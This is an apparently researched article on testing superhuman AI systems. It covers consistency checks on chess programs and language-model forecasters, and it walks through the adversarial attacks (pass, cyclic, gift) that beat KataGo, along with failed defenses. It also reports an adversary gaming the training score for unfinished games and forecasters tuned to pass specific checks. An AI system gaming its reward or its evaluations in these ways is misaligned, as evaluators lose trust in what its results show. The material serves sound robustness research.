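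The odd move history explains some of the failures. Lan and colleagues noticed that the network relied heavily on the last move. When they averaged its recommendations over two orderings of the moves, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% when two stones were allowed. Reordering the moves once is a crude correction, so we can't tell how many of the remaining failures also come from the odd history.

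The method fails as a way to beat KataGo, and Lan and colleagues say they could not steer a program into the positions they found. This limitation matters less if the aim is to learn whether the program evaluates positions correctly. People use Go programs to analyze positions they set up by hand, and a wrong evaluation misleads them however the position came about.

### Chess positions that should have the same value

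In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for sets of answers that cannot all be right. The judge needs a rule for how the correct answers to related inputs must be related. A single violation of the rule proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

A beginner can verify several rules that a chess program's evaluations should follow. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the position doesn't change the chances of the player to move. Neither does swapping the two sides' pieces and whose turn it is. If a player has only one legal move, playing it should leave the evaluation unchanged. The same is nearly true of the move the program recommends, because its evaluation already assumes good play.

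Fluri and colleagues applied these checks to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program similar to AlphaZero, using 400 search visits per position. Leela scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | More than 0.05 apart | More than 0.25 apart | More than 0.5 apart |
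|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because White could force checkmate. Here a person can also tell which evaluation was wrong by following the mating line.

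Eight times as many visits cut the number of failures on recommended moves only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Random sampling also missed many of the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the positions with the largest discrepancies, swaps pieces between them and makes small random changes. At 1,600 visits, discrepancies above 0.75 occurred in 0.01% of random positions and in between 0.08% and 0.2% of the positions the genetic algorithm examined.

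Programs that play about equally well can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman program, after adjusting their search so that both played about as well as Leela. In the version that evaluates positions with a neural network, scores before and after a recommended move differed by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of positions. The rate was 1.6% for the other version, which uses rules written by people and searches many more positions. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers cut its search to match the neural version's.

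### Probabilities that do not add up

Nobody can score a forecast until its outcome is known, which for some questions takes decades. Until then, people may be judging a forecaster that is better than they are. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). It was the first time an AI had won the seasonal contest, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

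It's too early to call these systems superhuman at forecasting in general. In a separate comparison reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a margin that luck could easily produce. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every program.

Consistency checks can reveal some forecasting errors before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and, asked separately, gives a 70% chance that someone else will win. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. If the correct probability that the candidate wins is p, the first forecast is off by |0.5 − p| and the second by |0.7 − (1 − p)|, which equals |p − 0.3|. These two errors total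 at least 0.2 whatever p is, so even a judge who knows nothing about the election can tell that at least one forecast is off by 10 percentage points or more.

A bettor could also profit from the mistake. If the forecaster buys bets at its own prices, the bettor sells it one ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins and another that pays $1 if someone else does. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whoever wins.

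Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this idea into a score. They calculate the profit a bettor could guarantee in a market where prices shift as the bettor trades. If the forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, the score is

inconsistency = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7, the score is about 0.043. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the score for 0.5 and 0.6. The same gap gets a higher score near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so they also miss 1 by 0.1, but their score is 0.057. This seems right, since a 1% chance and an 11% chance are very different bets.

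Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on questions about future events. The probabilities a model gives for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. They also asked for quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by successive years. GPT-4's answers clearly broke this rule in 16% of cases.

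The hardest check used Bayes' rule. The probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of B times the probability of A given B, because both products are the probability that A and B happen together. GPT-4 failed in 58.8% of cases, hardly better than the older model's 68.6%. But this check is stricter than the one on negations. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap between the two products and counted a result above 0.2 as a failure, so any gap above 0.04 failed.

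Models can also contradict themselves by chance, because they may answer the same question differently each time. To measure this, Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions instead of rewording them. Chance variation accounted for less than 20% of the serious failures on the rewording check.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues compared the consistency of several language models with their accuracy on questions that had already resolved. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

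Consistency was a useful guide to accuracy on average, but individual checks varied a great deal. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the simplest check, on an event and its negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models that did better on the check tended to forecast slightly worse.

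Some of the correlation exists because better models do better at most things. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Inconsistency across all the checks, measured by the betting score, had only slightly higher correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how far forecasts stray from what random sampling would produce, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

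The models in both studies are now old. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, remarks that current systems understand that probabilities add up to 100%. The simplest checks therefore probably reveal less than they did.

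Conditional questions may still be useful. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists them among the open challenges for AI forecasters that already match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. An example is how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Such forecasts are especially hard to score against events, because the question never resolves if the Democrats lose. A consistency check works whoever wins, and checks on conditional probabilities tracked accuracy best in Paleka and colleagues' tests.

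### Bail and human rights cases

Courts often disagree about the right decision, and if a defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed another crime on bail. Fluri and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's decisions were consistent with each other. If the model would refuse bail to a suspect, it should also refuse it to an otherwise identical suspect with a worse criminal record.

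GPT-3.5-turbo received the records of 1,560 suspects, along with ten altered versions of each record. Some versions had more or fewer earlier crimes, and others changed the current charge between a minor offense and a felony. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail to the original suspect but approved it for a version with a worse record.

They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether the facts of a case amount to a human rights violation. Rewording one randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the model was already close to undecided. But when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation", while only 7% changed in the other direction. Choosing that fact required access to the model's internals, and a tester without that access would have concluded that the model was quite stable.

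These legal checks require more judgment than rotating a chessboard, because people have to agree that one record is worse than another and that a reworded fact still means the same thing. Fluri and colleagues had a language model write the new wordings and checked them by hand, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some changes in meaning.

### Passing the check while being wrong

Consistency checks rule out some combinations of answers, but many wrong combinations still pass. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is useless, yet it never contradicts itself on negations or rewordings. Similarly, a chess program that scored every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks.

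Even a strong system can pass a consistency check and still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo, by default, averages its network's move probabilities over rotations and reflections of the board. A check based on rotation should therefore find little wrong with KataGo, yet it still loses to their adversary.

Developers can also build a system to pass a particular check. Paleka and colleagues did this with a program that asks a language model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. If the model gave the candidate a 50% chance of winning and everyone else a 70% chance, the program would return about 40% and 60%. If the candidate then wins, the adjusted forecast of 40% is worse than the original 50%. In their experiments, the adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program corrected for, but they did not reliably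 improve on other checks or become more accurate.

Fluri and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Its serious failures on negations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule.

For this reason, a check is more useful if the developer has not used it in training. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary write new checks that the forecaster seems likely to fail. These would be harder to prepare for than a fixed list, but they would still only test whether the forecaster's answers agree with each other.

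### Finished games and computer-checked proofs

A mechanical check can establish that an answer is right, which consistency checks cannot do. The clearest case is a proof in Lean. Someone still has to read the theorem statement and confirm that it states the intended claim, because a correct proof of the wrong statement would also pass. Reading the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof.

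The physics calculations were only partly like this. A program could compare two numbers, but one of them came from a person who might have made a mistake.

A finished game of Go has a definite winner, so it is a good test of attacks that win whole games. But the result does not show where the loser went wrong. The loser may have made one serious error or many small ones, and finding them takes the kind of analysis that Lan and colleagues did with their examiner. People can also disagree about how to score the game. Lan and colleagues argued that an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary won only because the computer rules counted stones that human players would have removed as dead. KataGo had trained under those rules, and a later version of the adversary won without relying on them.

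## KataGo: simple strategies that beat a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and stones never move once placed. Stones of one color that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players call a group alive if it can avoid capture and dead if it can't.

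A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules used in the KataGo experiments, players score a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround. White, who moves second, gets 6.5 extra points.

Human players agree at the end of a game on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer games need automatic scoring, so the usual computer rules, called Tromp-Taylor, treat nearly every stone still on the board as alive. A few dead black stones inside a white area can therefore keep White from scoring any of the empty points around them.

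### A robot that wins by lying down

The method used to attack KataGo comes from *Adversarial Policies* by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019). They attacked simulated robots that had learned simple contests through self-play. In one contest, the victim was a two-legged runner that had to get past a blocker and reach a finish line.

The victim stayed fixed while the adversary learned by trial and error. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

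The resulting blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues tested a second runner that could not see the blocker, because they had replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical value.

| Runner | Losses to an ordinary blocker | Losses to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
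| Can see its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary's wins must therefore have depended on what the runner saw. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

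The adversary did worse when it had less freedom to affect what the victim saw. In a sumo contest, where a robot that falls loses immediately, the adversary knelt in the center of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won less often than ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues also tried training the runner against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. It lay down where the runner would trip over it and won at least as often as the first adversary had.

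These robots were far less skilled than humans, and a slight change in a robot's movements can make it fall. A Go program chooses between separate moves and checks them by searching ahead, so it was unclear whether the same approach would work against one.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues combined the frozen victim with the search and training cycle that KataGo itself uses. Their method has four main parts:

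1. The adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns. If it also learned from KataGo's turns, it would learn to imitate KataGo.
2. Before each move, the adversary searches ahead. When the search reaches a position where KataGo would move, it asks KataGo's network for a reply.
3. The adversary's network starts with random weights. The attacker cannot see KataGo's weights, and a copy of KataGo would in any case tend to become a stronger ordinary player, while a random network is more likely to explore odd strategies.
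4. The adversary starts against early, weak versions of KataGo and moves to a harder one each time its win rate passes a threshold, at first 50% and later 75%.

The second part is the main change to the search. At its own turns, the adversary explores the move with the highest score, as an AlphaZero-style program normally does:

score = V + α × P × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value of the positions already explored after that move, P is the probability the adversary's network gives the move, N is the number of positions explored from the current one, n is the number explored after the move, and α is a constant. The second term is larger for promising moves that the search has barely explored.

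On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search draws a move at random from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives. An ordinary search would use the same rule for both players and look for KataGo's best reply. Suppose a trap wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo responds. An ordinary search will value the trap at close to zero. If KataGo's network gives an 80% probability to moves that ignore the trap, the adversary's search will value it at about 0.8.

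This is an exact model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength with search. A more accurate version runs a full KataGo search for every reply, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the first version.

An adversary that starts at random loses almost every game at first, but KataGo's training design lets it learn something about Go from those losses. The network also learns to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end of the game. The approximate best response method, which Timbers and colleagues used on AlphaZero, has a similar search and also starts against weaker victims, but it varies only how much those victims search.

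### The pass attack

The first successful adversary claimed one corner of the board, let KataGo surround the rest, and scattered a few weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily have captured most of these stones, but it passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules, the weak stones canceled most of KataGo's territory, so the adversary's corner was enough to win.

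The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search. Training the adversary took about 20 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research, or 0.13% of the estimated computation used to train KataGo. After its last move, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

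Many Go players, like Lan and colleagues, objected that the adversary had won on a scoring technicality. Several commenters on *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that KataGo's developers had built it to play under human rules and that the attackers had tested it under different ones.

One of the paper's authors replied that KataGo trains under many sets of rules and receives the current rules as part of its input. The rules in the experiment were at least as common in its training as any others, and the attackers had switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to please human opponents. A commenter who had claimed that the rules differed from those in training then checked the definitions and withdrew the claim. KataGo's training rules excuse players from capturing dead stones only inside territory whose borders the opponent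 could never capture, and the borders in the example games were not that secure.

KataGo's behavior with search also counts against the objection that it was playing by other rules. If it had been, looking further ahead would not have changed whether it passed. But with a few more visits, its search shows that it would lose if both players passed, so it plays on. The adversary's best win rate with the more accurate search fell from 88% against KataGo with 8 visits to 8% with 16 visits.

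The error was real but had little practical importance, because hardly anyone runs KataGo with so few visits. One commenter also argued that teaching the network to recognize these positions would be a poor use of its capacity, since search already handles them.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it still has legal moves outside its own secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,600 of its games against the patched version, which confirmed that it had been winning because KataGo passed early. The patch hardly affected KataGo's strength: with 2,048 visits each, the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original.

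*Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, explains that the patch was mainly meant to keep later adversaries from getting stuck on the same trick. Four simple scripted attacks, such as copying KataGo's moves in mirror image, almost never beat the patched program, even when it played without search. Someone who tried only those attacks might have concluded that the patched KataGo was robust.

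### A game won by the cyclic attack

Training against the patched KataGo produced an adversary with a different strategy. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a strong amateur player (6 dan), analyzes a typical game in *Game analysis*. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

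- **Moves 1 to 9.** The adversary opens with poor moves. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is already above 90%, and a strong human would also have a large advantage from this position.
- **Move 20.** The adversary starts a small, square-shaped group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards, the group is dead. Elsewhere, the adversary plays mostly near the edges, and KataGo takes control of the center.
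- **Move 74.** The adversary begins to use its "dead" stones. KataGo's stones around them form a ring that connects back to itself, and over more than 100 moves the adversary gradually surrounds that ring from outside.
- **Move 189.** Until this point, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that someone who had played for only a few months might have found it. KataGo plays elsewhere, and once the adversary has played move 189 the ring cannot escape.
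- **Move 298.** The game ends with the adversary ahead by 83.5 points.

Throughout most games like this one, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is far too late to save the stones. In another game, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. The estimate swung three more times before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. The adversary's estimates in these games changed much more slowly.

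Someone watching KataGo's confidence for signs of trouble would therefore usually have had no useful warning. The swings in the second game might have drawn attention, but they came late, and at one point KataGo became nearly certain again.

### How much search helps

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below. KataGo used up to ten million.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
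|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The games against the original version matter because the patch created a weakness. In some positions, the player who moves first in a contested area loses stones there, so the right move is to pass, which the patched KataGo often cannot do. In a separate experiment, an adversary learned to set up these positions and consistently beat the patched version, but it lost to the original. The cyclic adversary beat both, so it did not rely on a flaw introduced by the patch.

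The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so their win rates have a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points. The drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance. The drop from 97.3% to 82% is too large for that, so more search does help KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is impractical.

Wang and colleagues also took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost using one million visits. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

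One reason is that the adversary had trained against victims with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits. It seems to have learned to set traps that take more moves to complete, which KataGo has to look further ahead to see. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself. For an earlier version of the adversary, playing against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the average was 6.4.

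These win rates probably understate what a better attacker could achieve. Among the nine games the adversary lost to KataGo at one million visits, Pelrine found five in which it reached a winning position and then made a mistake. The adversary's search assumed that KataGo would reply without looking ahead. When the researchers reran the five positions with a more realistic model of KataGo, the adversary found the right move in all five, although one required simulating KataGo with 100,000 visits. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%.

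### What the attack cost

The cyclic adversary took about 2,220 V100 days to train, which is 14% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo and more than 100 times the compute used to train the pass adversary. Most of it went to running KataGo's own search in the later training games, since the adversary played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

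After about 220 million training steps, the adversary consistently beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, but won almost no games when it searched with 4,096 visits. The adversary still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, and training ended at 545 million. Someone who had stopped training at 400 million steps might reasonably have reported that a moderate amount of search protects KataGo.

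Professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo and studied with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Go programmers did know of other weak points, such as ladders, which are chases across the board that beginners learn early. KataGo's developers added a separate program that works out ladders and gives the network the answer. Developers can only make this kind of repair after someone has found the weakness.

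### Was the adversary simply better at Go?

The test for non-transitivity needed a weak player who could beat the adversaries, so Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a Go novice, played both. He beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games, according to *Human games*, another page on the project's website.

The team also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month, because a few games by one of the researchers would be weak evidence. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In all these games, the adversary's search modeled its opponents as KataGo, which put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because the attacks often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

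Some of those versions were much weaker than the one the adversary had trained against. By the end of its training, the pass adversary almost always beat the latest KataGo network but won only about 22% of games against a network from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. The cyclic adversary also did worse against a very early network than against the latest. A player who was simply stronger than the latest KataGo should have beaten the early versions even more easily. Pelrine's analysis suggests that the early network was no better at judging the ring. It played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the stones.

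#### A person learns the attack

Pelrine then studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help:

1. Build a small group inside the area the program controls, and let the program surround it with a ring of stones.
2. Surround the ring loosely from outside, while keeping enough of the rest of the board to win once the ring is gone.
3. Fill the ring's liberties until it cannot escape. The program usually plays elsewhere instead of defending.

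Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on KGS. In the one loss, he made the capture, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to any person or program. In other games, he beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, each using 100,000 visits.

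Pelrine's wins against different programs are the strongest evidence that the attack exploits a general weakness. A person could not have memorized enough precise sequences of moves to beat them all, so Pelrine must have learned a strategy that works in many positions. A computer-trained adversary's wins are weaker evidence because it might have found a precise sequence that confuses one network.

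#### Other programs

Wang and colleagues also played the adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), even though its search still modeled both opponents as KataGo.

These win rates are low, but a beginner should have won no games. Tony Wang pointed out in an online discussion that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250 players in the world. The adversary won these games with the same ring strategy. People have since used cyclic attacks against other strong programs. *Vision transformer*, on the project's website, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the vulnerable ones.

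An attack developed against one system can make another look safer than it is. The adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero might have led a tester to judge the program fairly safe, yet Pelrine won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits.

### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the attack. In each layer of KataGo's network, a point can receive information only from its neighbors, so the network probably counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. A stone might receive a count of three liberties from the east, add one of its own, and pass a count of four to the west.

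In a line or a branching shape, this method can give the right total. In a ring, the count can go all the way around and include the same stones again. A ring with five liberties might then appear to have ten or fifteen, enough for a group to be safe. To avoid the error, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so training did little to push the network toward the harder method.

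The post's author doubted that the explanation was complete, because KataGo correctly evaluates other surrounded groups. Wu replied that these correct evaluations support the explanation. When Wu edited the positions to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded, KataGo's evaluations became accurate again. Wu thought the explanation was more than 70% likely to be broadly right.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the ring inside the network. They prepared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with the ring broken by a change to one or two stones. The change barely affected the score and did not affect which groups were alive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

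They then compared the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Up to layer 25, the activations for the two positions looked fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a position from a real game, in one the researchers had constructed, and in one where the ring was actually safe. As a control, they changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual.

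This is good evidence that those channels respond to rings, but weaker evidence that they cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues say the problem may start in earlier layers. A more direct test would be to alter the channels and see whether KataGo then judged the ring correctly.

### Should anyone still call KataGo superhuman?

The LessWrong post argued that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong human players can beat the best ones. Some readers objected that Pelrine had not really won alone, because a computer had found the strategy using up to 14% of KataGo's own training budget and unlimited access to its network. One commenter doubted that someone who found a winning line by querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times would have beaten Carlsen.

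The post's author replied that players have always prepared with books, friends and computers, and that a match score does not record where a player's knowledge came from. Pelrine also had to understand the strategy and apply it in new positions. The author expects that only another top player could exploit a weakness in Carlsen's play, whereas the adversary that beats KataGo plays like a beginner.

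Press coverage raised similar doubts. Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, took Pelrine's 14 wins as a sign that "superhuman" can mean less than people assume, even within a single game. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* called the programs' superiority fragile. The researchers kept the word "superhuman", and *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, holds that a program can beat top professionals and still have serious weaknesses.

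Much of the disagreement is about what "superhuman" should mean. If it means better than the best humans under normal conditions, KataGo was superhuman before the attack, and the attack did not make it play any worse. If it means that no human can win, Pelrine's games show that KataGo is not superhuman. The first definition seems more useful because it keeps playing strength separate from robustness, but it has become harder to apply to Go. Pelrine played on a public server under ordinary conditions, and any strong amateur can now learn the strategy, so facing an opponent who knows KataGo's weakness may now count as normal conditions.

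In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training to try to remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues later found that new versions of the cyclic attack still worked.

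## KataGo after the attack: three defenses and how each failed

Go should be a good setting for building a robust AI system. The best programs play ordinary games far better than any person, and an attacker can choose only among legal moves. Perfect play would be both the strongest and the most robust, so in principle there is no tradeoff between the two, whereas making an image classifier harder to fool often makes it less accurate on ordinary images.

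Tseng and colleagues, who tested three defenses for Go programs, write that the cyclic attack gave defenders a clear first target. In this attack, KataGo surrounds a small group with a ring of stones and then loses the whole ring. A novice can easily learn to prevent this by capturing the small group before the ring runs out of liberties. A program that outplays every professional should be able to learn it too.

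### Three standards for a robust program

Tseng and colleagues judged the defended programs by three standards. One is human robustness, which a program lacks if a person of ordinary skill could take over for a few moves and turn a loss into a win. An all-knowing observer picks the moment, because otherwise the person would have to see the trap coming, but gives no hint about what to play.

The person must also improve the result on purpose. It does not count if a beginner spoils a trap by accident while wasting moves to capture stones that are already dead, which some beginners do until they understand the game better.

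Another measure is training-compute robustness, the compute needed to train a successful adversary that uses no more compute per move than the victim. Tseng and colleagues usually express it as a share of the compute used to train the victim. The measure is useful only when the attacker cannot see the victim's weights, because an attacker who can copy them needs no training to win half the games.

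The last standard, inference-compute robustness, concerns how well a program uses extra search. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues gradually increase the program's search against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program needs a larger increase to overcome the adversary than to overcome the copy, it is using the extra search poorly.

### Training on hand-made ring positions

Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its self-play training games from positions that already contain a ring. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more configurations. David Wu, KataGo's creator, reported in a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* that two months of this training had dramatically changed how the network evaluated many ring positions.

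Wang and colleagues tested a network from May 2023, after five months of the new training. The original adversary won none of 50 games against it when KataGo used 32 visits. If the adversary's true chance of winning each game were p, the chance of winning none of 50 would be

(1 − p)<sup>50</sup>

This falls to 2.5% when p, the adversary's win rate, is about 7%. A standard 95% confidence interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so the win rate was probably between 0 and 7%.

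The researchers then trained the adversary further, this time against the defended network. The adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, 128 times as much search as in the earlier test.

The calculation was correct, but it applied only to the adversary that played the 50 games. If that adversary had lost 1,000 games in a row, the upper bound on its win rate would have dropped to about 0.4%, but that bound still would not have applied to the fine-tuned version.

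Tseng and colleagues then attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. Both are superhuman with 64 visits.

| KataGo network | KataGo's visits | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Second fine-tuned cyclic | 65% | 13% |
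| December 2023 | 65,536 | Second fine-tuned cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | Large-ring cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Large-ring cyclic | 56% | 9% |

The last column includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary from which training continued. Counted the same way, the original cyclic adversary used 10% as much compute as its victim, whereas Wang and colleagues estimated 14%.

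#### The gift attack

The gift attack relies on superko rather than a ring. Superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo gives up two stones in a spot where it could normally capture one back, but here the recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. The adversary uses the extra move to complete a second eye, which saves a group that should have died.

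By move 24 of a sample game on the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. At move 344, the same mistake revived one of the adversary's groups, though KataGo still seemed to be ahead. At move 366, it made the mistake again on the other side of the board and lost the game.

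Giving up the stones would gain KataGo nothing even without the superko rule. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu describes the error as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The shape is fairly common in real games, but it is usually harmless because the moves come in a different order. When Wu changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions did not change. Wu's best guess is that the network has learned to ignore the rule because it is nearly always irrelevant.

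To find this attack, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the original adversary, which could beat KataGo without search but had not yet learned to attack rings. They hoped this would lead to something new, but the adversary first learned to exploit how training scored unfinished games, which was by the position at the move limit. It dragged games out with repeated captures until they reached that limit, and at one stage 59% of its games ended this way. The researchers then penalized such games more than the heaviest possible defeat, and the adversary stopped dragging them out.

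Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions, so the weakness was not new. Yet the gift adversary won no games against KataGo's 2022 network, even when that network had only 4 visits. The adversary had probably learned to steer one particular network into those positions and could not do the same with others.

Search does help against this attack. The gift adversary's win rate falls sharply beyond about 1,024 visits. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had learned the original attack, also made this one work, but only against KataGo at 1 visit. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. KataGo has to search enough to favor the gift but not enough to look two or three moves past it, which is hard for a person to arrange.

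#### Two more cyclic attacks

The second fine-tuned cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 network with a narrower version of the ring attack, building almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Pelrine tried to copy it and failed more than 20 times at 512 visits. The attempt that worked included a threat to capture other valuable stones, which seems to have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger to the ring.

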